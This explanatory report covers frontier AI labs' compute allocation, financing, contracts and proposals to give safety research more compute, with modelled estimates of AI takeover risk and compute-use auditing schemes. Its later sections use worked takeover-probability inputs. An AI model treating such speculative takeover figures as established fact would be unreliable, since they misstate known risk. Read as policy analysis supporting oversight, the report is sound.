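Pre-training is much harder to run on borrowed chips, because the chips have to combine their results at every step. If a model has 1 trillion weights and the correction to each weight takes up two bytes, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes. Sending it between two data centres at 100 gigabytes a second takes 20 seconds. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend two-thirds of their time waiting. Developers can shorten the wait by exchanging corrections less often, or by sending them while the next calculations run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s despite their slow connections, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes to designing the software and hardware together. Even so, chips scattered across many small serving sites are a poor substitute for a training cluster.

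Inference depends more on memory speed than training does, so a chip can be good at serving and mediocre at training. A lab can't use chips designed only for inference, like the one Dean projects for 2027, in its next pre-training run, but it can run automated researchers on them. Customers benefit from having the chips nearby. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all to an agent that works for an hour. Location should therefore restrict labs less as agents account for more of their traffic.

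Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It has developed its own software to distribute work across all of them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* says each platform gets specialised work, such as training, inference or research. The two reports are consistent if Anthropic can shift work between platforms when it needs to, but some jobs run better on certain chips.

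### DeepSeek's days and nights

DeepSeek moves machines between serving and research every day, according to the lab's own account from early 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. DeepSeek serves customers from all the machines when demand peaks during the day. At night it serves them from fewer and gives the rest to research and training. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, serving its V3 and R1 models took 278 nodes (machines with eight H800 GPUs each) at the peak and 226.75 on average.

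Taking the peak as the size of the pool gives the following ledger for the day:

| Use | Average nodes | H800-hours | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 226.75 | 43,536 | 81.6% |
| Released for research and training | 51.25 | 9,840 | 18.4% |
| Total | 278 | 53,376 | 100% |

The second row is the most that research could have received, since some of those hours may have gone to switching or idling. It is equivalent to 410 chips running around the clock. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million H800-hours. The released hours would match that total in a little over nine months, but the 2,048 chips that trained V3 could supply it in under two months of continuous use. Stopping a large run every morning and restarting it at night would be awkward, so small experiments and data generation fit the gaps better.

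The released hours may also have been a tiny part of DeepSeek's research compute. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, shared around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation for trading, inference, training and research. If that is right, the nightly switch moved less than 1 percent of the fleet on average, and "all the machines" must mean all the machines in the serving pool.

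Other companies have built similar systems. *Borrowing the Night*, from the AI video company Runway, describes a program that enlarges the serving fleet for the morning peak, shrinks it in the evening and lends the difference to research. Lim (2026) gives an example from LG AI Research in South Korea, in which 52 GPUs stood idle for about 12 hours a day, or 624 GPU-hours, before the lab began running research jobs on them at night.

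All three companies reclaim chips that customers weren't using. A lab whose customers want more compute than it can supply has fewer idle chips to reclaim, especially if those customers live in many time zones. DeepSeek also offered discounts at night, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025). Such discounts increase customer use during quiet hours, which leaves fewer chips for research.

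### What customers' compute earns

DeepSeek priced its serving compute at $2 per H800-hour, for a daily cost of $87,072. If it had charged R1 prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027 that day, or about $12.90 per chip-hour. Its real revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1 and the website and app were free. Still, the calculation suggests that taking a chip from paying customers at midday could cost several times the price of the chip-hour in lost revenue, while borrowing a spare one at night costs no revenue.

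The gap is large for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in $6.84. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of that compute to research, it would have added about $240 million, or 4 percent, to the $5.93 billion that already went to training, research and internal use. With Gan's elasticity of one half, research would have sped up by 2 percent. At that average rate, Anthropic would have lost $1.6 billion in revenue, before fees to the partners that resell its models, which is enough to buy nearly seven times as much compute as it moved.

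The average overstates the loss, because a lab can first take compute from the customers who pay least. It can also raise prices when capacity is short. Free access to Claude used up to $640 million of compute in the same period. Moving all of it to research would have increased research compute by up to 11 percent with no immediate loss of revenue, though some free users would probably have become paying ones.

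Gan infers from Anthropic's unmet demand that the company values another unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn by using that unit to serve customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. This inference applies only to the next unit of compute, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic would benefit from cutting serving heavily.

A brief drop in revenue probably wouldn't stop new chips from arriving. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Its compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, but that is about to grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. The $146.6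 billion would cover only about 17 months at that rate.

Some of the financing also depends directly on sales. Anthropic can pay part of its equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs. The interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. A lab that takes too much compute from customers could therefore pay more for chips it has already ordered.

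### Contracts that outlast a plan

Labs agree to pay for chips years before they know how they will use them. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gives the terms of Anthropic's largest commitments as they stood in September 2026.

| Supplier | Expected spending | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely no, except after a default |
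| Google | At least $111.1 billion to July 2033 | No, it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion to April 2036 | No, similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The four commitments that Anthropic can't easily leave add up to $413.7 billion, about 80 percent of the total. Other totals differ because they come from later versions of the prospectus or include different obligations. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both cover the version published in October, and the latter puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. An updated version lists $895.4 billion through 2045. These totals all cover many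 years, so they can't be compared directly with a lab's annual compute budget.

The contracts restrict a lab's total compute more than how the lab divides it. Anthropic has to pay Google whether it uses the chips for customers, research or nothing, so moving a chip from one job to another doesn't change the bill. Shrinking the fleet is expensive, and unwanted hardware may be hard to pass on to someone else. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, quoted by UA.News, considers TPUs harder to lease to a new user than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs on them.

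These terms also matter when a lab pauses training. Suppose the imaginary lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents stops reinforcement learning and other post-training for two weeks. That work takes 7 percent of its chip-hours, so the pause frees an average of 7,000 chips, or 2.4 million chip-hours, which the lab still pays for. If customers are waiting and the chips suit inference, serving can rise from 35 to 42 percent of the budget, a fifth more than usual. If the lab finds no other work for the chips, idle time rises from 5 to 12 percent. The pause can also speed up other research if the chips go to experiments, so a forecaster needs to know how the lab used them.

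### Renting, borrowing and building

A lab can add compute quickly if someone else has already installed it. Anthropic's compute spending rose by two-thirds between the first and second quarters of 2026, when it began renting from SpaceX. Deals like this add no chips to the world's supply, and they can push up prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 percent during the year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. At the higher price, a fixed dollar budget buys about 23 percent fewer GPU-hours.

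New capacity needs money long before it earns any. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The largest part works as follows:

- Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, which uses the money to buy TPU systems needing more than a gigawatt of power.
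- Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
- The investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.
- If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom covers part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The unsupported debt is also repaid later, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference in rates. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google supports the rent on them.

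Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading labs' compute. The evidence is good for Anthropic, since investors arranged much of the debt before its revenue jumped in 2026, but weaker for labs without a supplier willing to share the risk. The leases that let a lab's total compute grow also commit it to particular chips for five years, and the best split between training and inference could change a great deal in that time.

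Even well-funded labs face physical delays when they add compute. Anthropic's list of risks for investors includes late power connections, permits, legal challenges and chip shortages. Epoch AI thinks the company spread its data centres across several developers partly because each already controlled scarce sites with power and permits, so it could build at all of them at once.

### Running out of other people's chips

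Leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute because the labs have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how long chips take to start operating after they are sold. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, around 16 million were operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The labs' totals are also uncertain. They exclude chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the cloud companies' customers, which might add another 5 percentage points to the labs' share.

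OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If all three labs kept growing at OpenAI's rate and the world's stock kept tripling, their combined share would rise by a third each year:

| Share at end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
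| 25% | 33% | 44% | 59% | 79% | 105% |
| 30% | 40% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 126% |

The entries above 100 percent are impossible, and growth would hit a limit before reaching 100 percent because other users won't give up all their chips. Google's and Meta's leading AI labs already use perhaps 15 percent of the world's compute. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and scientific models also need chips. Leading labs could outbid some of these users, but each year of faster growth leaves fewer chips to bid for.

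After that, a lab could keep quadrupling its compute only if the whole industry did too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $8 trillion by 2030 even if it only doubled each year. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Without that growth, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years and labs could continue research on the chips they had.

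Slower compute growth would make a lab's choice of shares more important. In Gan's model, halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by at most the time the lab needs to double its compute. That maximum is six months if the lab's compute quadruples every year. If the lab's compute grew only as fast as the world's stock, the maximum would be 7.6 months if that stock tripled each year, and more than ten months at the 2.25-fold annual growth that Dean projects.

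## If safety research gets more compute, who gives it up?

A lab that promises safety research a larger share of its compute has to take the extra compute from serving customers, capability research or idle chips. In the imaginary lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents, safety research gets 5 percent of chip-hours. Raising that to 20 percent takes 15 percentage points, of which idle time could supply at most 5. Taking all 15 from serving would cut its compute by 43 percent, while taking them from the rest of research would cut that compute by 27 percent.

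If the lab doubles its chips at the same time, the other uses can still grow, but by 68 percent on average instead of 100.

### A share of what?

Gan notes that in July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. Because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, it shrank relative to OpenAI's capacity as that capacity grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that, about 21,000, would have been 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity a year later and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to the pledge, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

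In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover salaries as well as chips, so a lab could meet the target without giving safety research a third of its research compute.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes minimum shares of a lab's total compute for outside customers and safety research. In its example, at least 70 percent goes to customers and at least 25 percent to safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent and rise once the rules were working. Under the full minimums, a lab that began with Gan's reference split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers would have to move 45 percentage points out of capability research, with 20 going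 to safety and 25 to customers. Anthropic would have to at least double customers' share of its compute spending, even counting free users as customers.

Anthropic has published one figure for the share of compute that safety research gets now. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants labs to report. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety research got about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research in a sample week, which Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* dates to 13–20 July 2026. Anthropic classed compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so counting some of that compute as safety work would raise the figure. Gan adds that the company relied on best-effort labels. A single week also can't show whether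 6 percent is typical.

The table applies these percentages to the imaginary lab, where research and development, including safety, takes 60 percent of all compute.

| Source of the figure | Safety's share | Base | Share of the imaginary lab's total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | 5% after capacity has quadrupled |
| Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third | Research and development budgets | 20%, if compute gets the same share as the whole budget |
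| AI Futures Project, 2026 | At least 25% | All compute | 25% |
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research | 3.6% |

### Customers or capability research

Gan asks which source of extra safety compute reduces the risk of catastrophe more per unit of service customers lose. In his model, a regulator tries to minimise that risk during the takeoff period. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

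The first scenario takes all of safety's extra compute from customer services. The value of those services rises with the square root of their compute, so a lab that accepts an 11.5 percent loss in value can cut their share from 45 to 35.2 percent of compute. Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so nearly tripling the share makes learning only 36 percent faster. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and every milestone arrives on its original date.

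From there, Gan considers moving one more percentage point of compute to safety. Taking it from customers still causes no delay. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but also means living longer with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is more than five times as large as the second, so a point taken from research reduces risk 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

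The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases when the takeoff ends. If customers can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent at that point, and each day of delay postpones the jump. If the chips suit training but not serving, customers stay at 45 percent and lose much less by waiting. The table converts Gan's results for one percentage point into more familiar units.

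| | Customers pay | Research pays, customers can use the released compute | Research pays, customers can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the takeoff | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Services lost, as a share of those in the takeoff period | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | 1.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Fall for each 1% of services lost | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

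Taking compute from customers loses less in the middle case, and taking it from capability research loses less in the last one. The losses are equal when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. A lab should take the next percentage point of safety compute from customers if their share would be above that threshold, and from capability research if it would be below.

### What moves the threshold

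The threshold depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Gan changed them one at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual share for capability research | 50% | 65% | 97.4% |
| | | 35% | 46.6% |
| Compute elasticity of research | 0.5 | 0.3 | 98.2% |
| | | 1 | 41.1% |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Nine-tenths | 116% |
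| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | 34.5% | 106.5% |
| Productivity of safety research | As fitted | A tenth | 38.2% |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 9 months | 60.6% |
| | | 36 months | 60.9% |

Safety research keeps 5 percent of compute in the baseline, so customers can get at most 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is always the better source of extra compute for safety. A larger research share raises the threshold because one percentage point is then a smaller fraction of research compute, and losing it causes less delay. A larger permitted loss of services also raises the threshold, because customers who have already given up a lot of compute value the remainder more highly. If safety research is unproductive, the extra time from slowing down is worth less and the threshold falls.

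The threshold depends even more on how customers value compute. Replacing the square root with a fourth root, which makes extra compute less valuable to customers who already have plenty, raises the threshold to 240 percent. Gan describes this curve as a choice about how to value services, so the 63.5 percent is better read as an example than as a regulatory target.

Gan nevertheless concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, capability research is the cheaper source in every case once its usual share exceeds 64 percent, and at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers.

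The margin is thinner than those two numbers suggest. Without free users, the 73 percent could be as low as 66. If 6 percent of that went to safety, capability research could have received only about 62 percent. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below the level at which his answer changes.

### Where the risk figures come from

The catastrophe probabilities in Gan's model are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The forecasters there suppose that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover and that strict regulation could cut this to around 40 percent. They say they are highly uncertain and give the numbers as an example. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent.

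With those inputs, giving safety 14.8 percent of compute throughout the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. The probability falls to 51 percent if the lab makes the same sacrifice but starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability gains. This timing helps because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later danger, and because customers lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

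If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the better-timed plan lowers it to 14 percent, and the 63.5 percent threshold stays the same. The model is therefore more useful for judging which source could give up compute with less loss than for estimating how much that compute would improve safety. It also assumes a single lab, a regulator who can see every use of compute, and perfect enforcement.

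### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. In one version of the model, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio, with a 25 percent share for safety advancing capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research would.

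If the compute to raise safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent comes from customers, even this modest side effect speeds up capability research by about 2 percent in Gan's research-pace equation, so capability dates move earlier. In the same equation, the AI Futures Project's minimums lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months without side effects, but only to about 28 months with them.

A lab could also relabel capability research as safety research to meet its quota. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would limit this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule is looser, since it moves work into that category only if the work helps capabilities at least as much as safety. Anthropic's 6 percent safety share would probably be lower under the paper's definition.

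The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the code and results of everything they run on the compute set aside for safety, which would avoid most of these judgements. A lab that used this compute for capability research would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. But labs might keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore allows some secrecy, for example about a model's architecture, and auditors would decide disputed cases.

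### Rivals

Gan's single-lab model represents competition only as a 12-month limit on delay. In another paper, Gan models three competing labs and finds that when one adopts a slower pace, the others slow down too, but by less. In this three-lab model, requiring every lab to give 25 percent of its compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent if the labs are otherwise free to race. A shared limit on capability research that stretches the takeoff to 69 months lowers it to 4.1 percent, but that requires a longer delay than the single-lab model allows.

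Competition is a stronger objection to taking compute from capability research than to taking it from customers. A lab that uses less compute for serving keeps its place in the capability race, but it may lose revenue and customers to rivals. Neither of Gan's models includes that loss.

Foreign labs might ignore an American rule. The AI Futures Project replies that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have less capable American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal.

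### What an auditor could see

Dean and Larsen propose that labs record every job in a database, including its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Records of research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and a link to any AI agent that launched the job. Records of customer use would show the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later trained on the output. The lab would then publish what share of its compute went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

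In their illustrative disclosure for a lab under no restrictions, serving customers takes 19 percent of compute, capability research 64 percent, other research 4 percent, misuse monitoring 4 percent and idle time 7 percent. The remaining 2 percent is customer use that the lab later trains on. That category matters because a lab could otherwise have an outside company generate training data and count the work as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would deal with the same loophole by having labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

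An auditor who knows how many chips the lab has can check whether the recorded hours and idle time add up to the total available. The records can also show whether a job was training or inference, who started it, and whether safety's share changed. Anthropic would need more detailed accounts than it keeps now, since it says in its prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

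Chip-hours alone can't show what a job was for. The auditor would have to read the code, and even then might not foresee that a safety result will later improve a commercial model. Some customers' contracts prevent the lab from keeping transcripts, which makes those customers' use harder to classify. Work done on another company's chips might not appear in the database.

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a lab had mislabelled 10 percent of that compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it as mislabelled. They think stronger auditing could limit errors to around 6 percent even if labs tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the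 whole safety share at a lab like Anthropic, where safety gets 6 percent of research compute, or about 4 percent of the total.
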